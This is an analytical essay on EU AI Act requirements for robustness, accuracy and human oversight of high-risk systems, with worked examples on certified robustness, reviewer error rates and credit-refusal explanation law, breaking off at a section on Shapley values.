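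Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of medical image classifiers. Both studies used the same general type of neural network and measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. In the first, researchers tested a system that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides by running six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and recording how often the attacks succeeded. In the second, researchers trained a system to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other X-rays from the same hospital and on an American collection. Both teams could truthfully report that they had tested robustness, but neither test would have revealed the problem that the other was designed to find.

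A provider could game Article 15 because it would choose its own perturbations, as the researchers in each study did. A company that suspected its X-ray system would do badly on American patients could run the six attacks instead and present the results as its robustness report. A standard that only required companies to identify relevant perturbations and test for them would not prevent this, unless someone outside the company could challenge the selection.

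### General standards or one for each use

Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set shared principles, vocabulary and the minimum evidence providers must show. Below them, a standard for each domain would list the relevant perturbations, explain their causes, and point to suitable tests and remedies. The standards organisations would also keep a public repository of good practice, including benchmarks, where providers could add new methods and report what had worked. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision, would also be specialised.

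The Commission has tended to take the opposite approach. Its research centre, the JRC, wanted a small number of requirements that apply across all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also wanted the general ones to be clear and prescriptive enough to use in a particular case. Tamponi and colleagues call this combination hardly feasible. They find more support in the Commission's formal request, which allows domain-specific specifications and calls for standards that at least offer a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them.

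The substantive case for layered standards is strong. Fog affects a car's camera but not a credit score, so any requirement that applies to both will be too general to test. Still, a few general standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain, as Tamponi and colleagues accept. They also spare a company that sells to both hospitals and banks from learning two sets of rules.

The proposal would be hard to carry out. The Commission says the committee is already short of experts, and writing separate standards for policing, schools, hospitals and hiring would take many more. Guidance from the repository could come sooner, but following it would not bring a presumption of conformity. It would be more realistic to write only a few domain standards, starting in fields such as medical imaging where researchers have already worked out many of the tests.

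### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Europe has one general document on robustness testing, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international technical report that became a European one in December 2023. According to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), it "provides background about existing methods" for neural networks, so it explains the options without requiring any of them. Tamponi and colleagues describe the report as covering three kinds of method. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from a reference set. Empirical methods rely on experiment and expert judgement. Formal methods give mathematical proof, but under restrictive assumptions. A later part of the series, still a draft in early 2026, covers the statistical methods in more detail.

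A regulator might want proof that a classifier is robust, and the property usually proved is robustness within a distance ε (epsilon). A classifier f is robust at an image x within ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. One common way to measure the distance is to square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. If the property holds, no attacker can change the classifier's answer for x without altering the image by more than ε.

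Checking every possible x′ is hopeless for a large network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a way round this in 2019, known as randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and asks the classifier about every copy. The most common answer becomes the system's output. A small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and because the old and new clouds mostly overlap, the vote can't change much. The guaranteed radius is:

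R = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p<sub>A</sub> is the probability of the most common answer, and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the system classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a picture as "stop sign" and 10% as "speed limit". Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. In practice, the system estimates both probabilities from a finite number of copies, so it uses cautious values, and the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty.

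This guarantee is a real achievement because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it is very narrow. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, contains 150,528 separate values. If those values run from 0 to 1, brightening every one by a single step on the usual 255-step scale moves the image a distance of about 1.5, more than twice the guaranteed radius, although no one would notice the change. The classifier would probably still recognise the stop sign, but this is no longer guaranteed. Fog changes every pixel by far more than one step, so it also falls outside the guarantee.

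A new camera has the same effect, since it alters colour and sharpness across the whole picture. When the patient population changes, the certificates from the test set don't apply, because an X-ray of a different patient is not a slightly altered copy of an X-ray in that set. The hospital could compute a fresh certificate for the new image, but this would only show that very similar images get the same diagnosis, even if that diagnosis is wrong. A system can therefore have a certificate for every image and still perform worse when it moves to another hospital, which is a well-documented problem with medical AI.

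Smoothing also has drawbacks. More noise increases σ, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p<sub>A</sub> and can cancel the gain. The system has to run the classifier many times for each image. The certificate applies only to the version that takes the vote, so a provider that certified that version but sold the faster original would be selling an uncertified product.

### Defences that passed their own tests

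Most attempts to protect classifiers came without a proof that they worked. In the mid-2010s, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Other researchers soon published defences. They typically trained a protected classifier, ran the known attacks against it and reported that most failed. Then another team would study the defence, write an attack specifically for it, and bring the classifier's accuracy down again, sometimes to almost zero. This went on for years, and carefully reviewed defences were among those broken.

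Many of these defences had a similar flaw. The usual attacks calculate which tiny change to each pixel would push the classifier furthest towards an error, make that change and repeat. A defence could disrupt this calculation, for instance by rounding the pixel values, without removing the inputs that fooled the classifier. The usual attacks then failed, and researchers reported success in good faith, but an attacker who knew about the rounding could work around it. Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to attack it with methods designed to exploit how it works.

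A standard that fixed its list of attacks in advance would put every provider in the same position as those early authors, with a commercial reason to test nothing beyond the list. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and there is already evidence of it here. A better test would give a skilled person full knowledge of the system and a set amount of time to break it. However, two good attackers may well get different results, and the Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests. One compromise would be to use a fixed list as the minimum for passing and also require an open-ended attack whose findings go into the file. The open-ended attack would give the authority no clear pass mark, but providers would find it much harder to tune their systems to it.

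EN 304 223, a security standard published in January 2026 by ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations, sets out 13 principles for securing an AI system from design to disposal. They cover awareness of threats, secure design, risk assessment, human responsibility, asset tracking, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation, testing, communication with users, updates, monitoring, and the safe disposal of data and models. None of them sets a measurable level of security. Developers must test a system's security before release, but the standard does not specify what share of attacks the system must withstand. It is a process standard, useful for companies that have never considered who can access their training data.

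CEN-CENELEC is preparing a separate cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282. It covers tampering with training data and inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes. According to its abstract, it will provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. In Lithuania, the public enquiry on the draft ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026. If the final version keeps these criteria, it could be the first AI Act standard to address the strength of a defence as well as the procedure for choosing one.

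### Accurate enough for what?

Attackers may never target most high-risk systems, but every system makes ordinary mistakes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examine what it would take to call a system accurate enough, taking as their example software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The paper has no dataset of its own. It opens with an app whose makers claimed "99.8% accuracy".

Suppose that 10,000 people use such an app and 20 of them have melanoma. A program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 9,980 times, which is 99.8% accuracy, and it finds no cancer at all. A second program flags 500 people, including 18 of the 20 with melanoma. Its accuracy is only about 95%, yet it is the only one of the two worth having. (The news headline that the paper cites refers to "ruling out cancer", which probably means the share of the app's all-clears that were correct. The useless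 program would score 99.8% on that measure too.)

The developer first has to choose a metric. The second program has a recall of 90%, meaning it finds 90% of real melanomas, but its precision is under 4%, meaning that fewer than 4% of its warnings are right. A developer could give missed cancers more weight to reflect their greater harm, but would then have to say how many unnecessary appointments equal one missed cancer. The developer also has to choose whether to merge the metrics into a single score. Developers often do, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this hides the judgement behind the score, so an inspector would struggle to work out which errors the developer cared about. They recommend reporting the metrics separately.

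The third choice concerns measurement. The test data must resemble the people who will use the system. Even if a developer balances the data by sex and by ethnicity, it may include too few Black women to reveal a problem. Group results are also much less certain than overall ones. If the recruitment software company tests its product on 1,000 suitable applicants and the software finds 900 of them, the true rate, allowing for chance, is probably between 88% and 92%. If only 50 of those applicants were over fifty, and the software found 45 of them, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The company could truthfully report 90% for both without showing that the second figure is less certain.

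The last step is to set the threshold. Human performance seems a natural benchmark, but someone must decide whether that means an average dermatologist or the best one. The threshold also depends on how the system is used. A system that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologist, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor could be useful with weaker results.

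Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds cannot work, and that the Act should instead make providers choose their own deliberately and document their reasons. They are right about a single threshold for all high-risk systems, but their conclusion goes too far for a single type of product. The Commission already fixes metrics and thresholds for HIV tests, which required weighing the very different harms of a missed infection and a false alarm. Setting them for melanoma software with one stated purpose is not obviously harder, though deciding which job applicants a program may overlook would be.

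### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can meet the same accuracy threshold, each being right 78% of the time, but be wrong about different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It arises because developers make many arbitrary choices, such as which records to train on or which random starting point to use. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this matters legally because the Act's documentation rules require accuracy to be reported for "specific persons" as well as overall.

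One proposed measure is the conflict ratio. The provider trains many models, keeps those whose accuracy is close to the best one's, and runs them all on the same person's data. The ratio is the share of those models that reach the minority decision. If 90 of 200 comparable models would shortlist a warehouse applicant and 110 would not, the ratio is 0.45. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

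Frohnapfel and colleagues first tried this on artificial data in which half the cases were effectively coin tosses. When they trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 cases and varied only the settings, the models' predictions agreed far too often, which obscured much of the uncertainty. Training only 200 models on random resamples of the data gave a much more accurate picture of it. The best model in this experiment scored about 78.2% on the test. If half the cases are coin tosses, the highest expected accuracy is 75%, so the extra three points were almost certainly luck, which is common when someone picks the best of thousands of models on one test set. A provider that chose its product this way would report an inflated accuracy figure in its documentation.

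The second experiment used about 1.7 million records from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, to predict whether a person had a job. The researchers compared six ways of varying the training data, training 253 decision trees (models that answer through a series of simple questions) for each. The best tree was right about 77.6% of the time. Training every tree on the same 7,000 records again revealed the fewest conflicts, while resampling gave results close to those from entirely fresh data. Retraining a few hundred small models takes little computing power, so an auditor could plausibly do it. Retraining a system built on a large language model that many times would take far more.

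However, the definition of "comparable" is generous. Frohnapfel and colleagues kept every model within ten percentage points of the best, so a tree that was right 68% of the time counted as an alternative to one that was right 78% of the time, despite making about 45% more errors. Some of the conflict must come from these weaker models, and a narrower margin would probably reduce it. Agreement between models can also mislead, because if they all learned from the same biased hiring records, they could all reject the same good applicant and give a conflict ratio of zero.

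The legal argument is also strained. A provider can't know who will apply for a job at a customer's warehouse next year, so legislators may have meant kinds of people more than named individuals. Frohnapfel and colleagues recognize this and suggest that providers give deployers a tool for calculating the ratio on each new case. They acknowledge that this goes beyond deployers' current duties. An employer could then have a recruiter carefully review the applicants with high ratios. The recruiter would at least know that an equally good program might have ranked them differently, which a single score doesn't show.

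## Human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design every high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. For example, a recruiter might check a program's ranking of candidates before rejecting anyone. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore supposed to catch problems that the accuracy and robustness tests missed. The evidence on whether people can do this is not encouraging.

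### What an overseer must be able to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
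- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it covers what overseers must be enabled to do, not how well they must do it. For example, a provider must make it possible for overseers to override an output, but nobody has to show that they override the right outputs.

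Article 14 names automation bias, and it is unusual for a statute to name a psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Providers only have to enable awareness of the bias, which they can document with a training slide or an on-screen warning. But a recruiter who knows about automation bias can still approve CVs without proper scrutiny after reviewing two hundred in a day.

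Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station's camera footage against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The value of the second check depends heavily on its independence from the first. If each of two officers misses 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. If the second officer can see that the first has approved the match, the figure could be close to 30%. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. A legislature can therefore remove the protection in cases where a false match may lead to an arrest or a deportation.

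The provider decides which oversight measures a system needs. It builds them into the product where technically feasible, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. Under Article 26, the deployer must then assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. VDE, a German engineering association, adds that the deployer must follow the instructions for use and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a deployer becomes a provider if it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to sift CVs would therefore also take on the design duties in Article 14.

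Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly. The provider must make overseers aware of it, but the employer decides how many CVs each recruiter must review per hour and whether managers complain when someone overrides the software. Those conditions probably affect over-reliance at least as much as the design of the screen does.

### The draft standard and the Commission's guidelines

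The committee gave human oversight a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, when it reorganised its trustworthiness framework. In February 2026, ETUC still listed human oversight in Part 1, together with logging and transparency. DIN published the English draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

DIN's table of contents for the draft lists three categories of oversight measures: reviewing past outputs, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring the system continuously. Other clauses cover the time available to react, systems too fast for anyone to intervene, and overloaded overseers. The most promising heading is "Testing for automation bias", because testing goes further than the awareness the Act requires. However, the clause is short, sharing one page with the clause on awareness and the start of another on interpreting outputs, while the rules for biometric systems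 take up about two pages. In half a page, the draft could tell providers to run a test, but it could hardly describe the test and set a passing result.

AESIA has published a guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, and ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard with guidance on human oversight, reached its final ballot in February. Neither gives a provider a presumption of conformity.

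The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk, not how to oversee them. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on classification because it does not change the system's intended purpose. A provider therefore can't avoid the Act's other requirements by adding a reviewer, or by arguing that its software only advises a recruiter who makes the decision.

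### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose that recruitment software labels each applicant suitable or unsuitable, and is wrong at rate e. A reviewer overrides wrong outputs at rate d and right ones at rate f. Since there are only two labels, overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right one spoils it. The errors left after the review are the wrong outputs that the reviewer let through and the right ones that the reviewer spoiled:

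final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If the software assesses 1,000 applicants with an error rate (e) of 5%, it gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of those errors (d) corrects 20, leaving 30. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 5% of the 950 correct decisions (f), that adds 47 or 48 errors. The final error rate is 7.75%, compared with 5% without review. The reviewer therefore increases the number of errors by more than half, despite catching 40% of the software's mistakes and seldom changing its correct decisions.

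A review reduces errors only if the final rate is below e:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f < e

Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives:

(1 − e)f < ed

The left side is the share of all outputs that the reviewer spoils, and the right side is the share that the reviewer corrects. In other words, more than half of the overrides have to be right. In the example, only about 30% are. Dividing both sides by ef gives the break-even condition as a ratio:

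d/f > (1 − e)/e

When the software is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to reduce errors. The reviewer in the example is only eight times as likely. If the software were wrong 20% of the time, the ratio would only need to be above 4, and the same reviewer would cut the error rate to 16%. At an error rate of 1%, the ratio would need to be above 99. A reviewer who reduces errors when the software is poor can therefore start adding them as the software improves, even if the reviewer's behaviour stays the same.

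This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a wrong output left in place does three times as much harm as a mistaken override, the required ratio at 5% falls from 19 to a little over 6, and the reviewer in the example becomes worth having. Emergency stops on machinery are an extreme case, since an unnecessary halt wastes a few minutes, while someone may lose a hand if a fault is missed. However, if there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so some of the overrides counted in d would correct nothing.

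Another option is to show the reviewer only the doubtful cases. This should prevent many mistaken overrides, but it relies on the system to detect which cases it may get wrong. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), disputes that assumption. According to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the paper says that many systems have no mechanism for handing over unfamiliar cases. Its example is Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in Britain's National Health Service, which failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. If a system flags only 30% of its own errors, a reviewer who sees only the flagged cases can catch at most 30% of the errors.

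### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would stop an AI system from discriminating in hiring and lending decisions (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from an AI system programmed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The researchers also held interviews and workshops to learn more about how people used the advice.

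The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, according to the research centre's own summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025). The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The two descriptions can both be true if the professionals followed both systems equally rarely, but they suggest different problems. A warning about automation bias would be of little use to people who mostly followed their own judgement and prejudices.

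Either way, the participants did not filter out the discrimination. In the formula, a reviewer who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often has a d/f ratio of 1, which makes the results worse whenever the software is right more than half the time. The experiment doesn't quite measure d and f, because a discriminatory system can still recommend the best candidate in many cases and a fair one can make mistakes. Still, it is hard to see how reviewers could remove discrimination while following both systems equally often.

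This may not be the reviewers' fault, because a recruiter sees one recommendation at a time, and preferring a particular man to a particular woman can look reasonable in each case. A pattern of discrimination appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions, so reviewing past outputs in bulk is a more promising form of oversight here than approving them one by one.

The study covers two professions in two countries, and people might take more care over a real applicant than in an experiment, or less when they have hundreds of files to get through. Still, the results fit with other evidence, including an experiment in which biased AI advice made hospital clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. They also suggest that a company worried about discrimination should pay to fix the software before paying for reviewers.

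### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green cites evidence that people struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and that their overrides often fail to improve its decisions. He argues that policies relying on human oversight therefore offer little protection.

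Green thinks such a policy can be worse than having none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. A public agency may be unable to defend letting software decide who gets a benefit, but it can defend software that advises a caseworker, even if the caseworker nearly always agrees with it. Oversight also lets the agency and the company that built the software blame the caseworker for its harmful mistakes, because the caseworker had the final say. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

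Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for a given decision and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An agency could not cite its caseworkers as a safeguard without evidence that they could catch the software's errors.

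This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because a provider of recruitment software, for example, must also meet the requirements on data, accuracy and robustness. But Article 14 assigns overseers the risks that remain after the other requirements are applied, so a provider that fails to reduce a risk could list "human review" as the remedy in its risk file. A clause headed "Limitations on residual risk", in the draft standard's part on measures left to deployers, might restrict this.

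Green's remedy would need some adapting. He wrote about governments, which answer to voters, and no elected body approves a warehouse's recruitment software. His requirement for evidence transfers more easily, because the Act already makes providers assess their systems before sale, and they could test the oversight at the same time. A small company might reasonably object to paying for a behavioural experiment when its competitors rely on a training slide. That is an argument for putting the test in the standard, so that every provider who relies on the standard bears the cost.

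### What error rates leave out

Even if all of this is true, there are reasons to want a person in charge. A rejected applicant may have relevant information that was not on the CV, and needs to reach someone who can listen and change the decision. People also want somebody to answer for decisions that affect their lives, which software can't do. And an average error rate is a poor guide to rare, severe failures. If a faulty update makes the software wrong about 60% of applicants, even the reviewer from the earlier example would bring the rate down to 38%. More usefully, the reviewer would probably notice the problem and stop the system.

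These are good reasons to give someone the authority to intervene, but they don't require that person to approve every output. Appeals are a better fit. Assuming that people have some idea of their own merits, applicants who challenge a rejection are more likely than average to have been wrongly rejected. If the software was wrong about 25% of them, the break-even condition requires d/f to exceed only 3. The reviewer who did harm by checking everyone would now reduce the error rate among appeals from 25% to about 19%. The applicant's own account should further improve the reviewer's judgement.

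Accountability also depends on how much time and authority the reviewer has. A recruiter who has thirty seconds per CV and a manager who dislikes delays can be blamed for a bad decision, but could hardly have prevented it. Courts may also give such a review little weight, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A recruiter who hears appeals, examines a sample of past decisions and can suspend the software may well do more for applicants than one who clicks "approve" five hundred times a day.

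### What a standard would have to measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways of checking compliance with Article 14 that range from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the company has named an overseer, that the overseer attended a course, and that the system has a stop button, but all of this could be true of the reviewer who raised the error rate from 5% to 7.75%.

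An override rate is easy to calculate from logs that companies will have anyway, but it doesn't show whether the overrides were right. The reviewer in the example overrode 6.75% of outputs, while a perfect reviewer would have overridden 5%. If a standard treated a high rate as a sign of diligence, this reviewer would score better than the perfect one. A minimum rate would encourage reviewers to change decisions at random to meet it.

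A useful test would measure d and f separately, on cases with a known right answer. For the recruitment software, the provider could assemble 4,000 applications that a panel of experienced recruiters had already judged, including 200 that the software got wrong. Ordinary recruiters would then review the software's outputs at their normal speed. At two minutes per application, twenty recruiters would need about a day. A test with only 200 wrong outputs and 200 right ones would be faster, but reviewers who find mistakes in half the files will soon become more suspicious than they would be at work.

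Even the smaller test would be informative. If the recruiters overrode 80 of the 200 wrong outputs and 10 of the 200 right ones, d would probably lie between 33% and 47%, and f between about 3% and 9%. The most favourable combination gives a ratio of about 17, which is short of the 19 needed when the software is wrong 5% of the time. For most jobs, establishing the right answers would be the harder part of the test, because they would depend on a panel's opinion of each applicant rather than on a fact such as a biopsy result. If the panel shares the software's biases, it will mark biased decisions as correct. The provider should therefore also compare the override rates for men and women and for older and younger applicants, which requires a larger test.

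Good results in a test may not last, because attention tends to fade when errors are rare and an employer can increase the workload after buying the software. The provider could state the conditions under which it measured the rates, such as a maximum of thirty applications an hour, and the deployer would have to keep to them. Deployers could also continue testing during normal work. At airports, for example, software occasionally inserts the image of a gun or a knife into the X-ray of a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices. An employer could insert test applications in the same way, as long as it used the results to evaluate the oversight arrangement and not to discipline individual recruiters. Otherwise, recruiters would start looking for the tests instead of the mistakes.

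An inspector could also measure an overseer's authority by timing how long it takes them to stop the system, and by checking how often managers reverse their overrides and whether the managers had good grounds. A recruiter who needs a director's signature to suspend the software has little power to stop it.

The standard would also have to specify what happens when the oversight fails its test. The provider could give reviewers more time, limit them to appeals and samples of past decisions, or stop claiming that they reduce a particular risk. If it dropped the claim, it would have to include another remedy for that risk in its risk file.

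## Explaining automated credit decisions

An appeal is of little use to people who don't know why a program rejected them. Lenders have faced this problem for longer than most other users of scoring software. In the United States they have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that European data protection law includes a right to an explanation. To comply with either law, a lender must be able to say truthfully why a model refused a particular person. That is easy if the model is a short table of points, but much harder if it combines a thousand pieces of data.

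### Reasons for refusal in American law

Since amendments in 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that refuses credit to state its "principal reasons". The lender must send its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal letter, known as an adverse action notice, must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) identifies two purposes behind the duty. The notice should show people where their application fell short, so that they can improve it or correct a mistake in their records. It should also discourage discrimination, because a lender that has to explain itself will find it harder to act on a bad reason.

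The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the detailed rules, called Regulation B. Under its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Under the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or a failing score.

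Regulation B includes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, and a lender that properly uses the CFPB's forms satisfies the duty to give reasons. This resembles Europe's presumption of conformity on a smaller scale and carries a similar risk. A lender whose model penalises certain purchases could tick the nearest box, "credit history", and the applicant would then look for a mistake in the wrong records.

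### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB tried to close off that option in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to lenders using complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the checklist. Lenders could not rely on the sample reasons if these did not reflect the actual one, according to a summary by ICBA, a community bankers' association, in *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023).

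The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car-loan companies whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. The companies had never checked whether their methods for selecting the reasons given in their notices produced accurate results. Examiners ordered them to test and validate those methods, and were still reviewing the companies' reports when the document came out in January 2025. The document doesn't name the companies or estimate how often their notices were wrong. It also doesn't specify what a valid method would have to achieve, so each company had to set its own pass mark, much as the recruitment software company did with its 55%.

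On 12 May 2025, under a new administration, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents, listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The accuracy requirement still applies because it comes from the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation, which remain in force. The law firm Venable advised lenders in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits would continue to shape what others expected of them. Lenders can no longer cite a current federal circular on complex models, but a model's complexity still isn't a defence under the rule.

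A later change matters more for discrimination. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that the CFPB stopped recognising disparate-impact liability under the Act on 21 July 2026. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The new rule still requires the notices and still bans treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

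The notices cannot make up for the loss. In the January 2025 examinations, CFPB staff found that credit card lenders' models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. For most of the models reviewed, staff could build an alternative that appeared to reduce the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well. As with the biased hiring advice, the disparity showed only across many decisions, so no single applicant's letter could have revealed it.

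### A right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. People affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases, they can also give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. An American applicant receives a notice without asking, whereas a European generally has to know about the right to an explanation and use it.

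SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that these rules did not apply to it because it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in the December 2023 ruling mentioned earlier, which held that a score can itself be an automated decision. Otherwise, the bank would have had to explain a score it did not understand, and the agency, which did understand it, would have owed the applicant no explanation. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the judgment did not settle how much an agency has to disclose.

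The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the firm had reached its conclusion, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, which could hardly explain the refusal. An Austrian court ordered the firm to provide a proper explanation, but the firm supplied nothing more, arguing that the rest was a trade secret.

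An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the firm should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information. But the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The firm must instead explain, in plain terms, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

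If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. This arrangement is sensible because few applicants could check a scoring formula, while an authority can hire an expert to do it. However, the expert only gets involved if the firm objects to disclosure. CK could tell that her explanation was wrong because it contradicted the refusal, but probably no one would challenge a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal.

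The AI Act, a newer law, extends these rights to some decisions that software does not make alone. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on a high-risk system's output and the person believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank would therefore have to explain the decision even if an employee had made the final choice, and it would need enough information from its software supplier to do so.

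It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the sections that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk apply from December 2027. Article 86 is outside those sections, so it may formally apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that no such systems exist until the classification rules take effect. The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive is more straightforward. A borrower whose credit check involves automated processing can ask the lender for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a legal blog, member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

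### How Shapley values rank the reasons

For decades, lenders mostly used scorecards, which award points for characteristics such as card use or length of credit history and add them up. Regulation B's interpretation describes two ways to find the principal reasons for a denial from a scorecard, both of which need only subtraction. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

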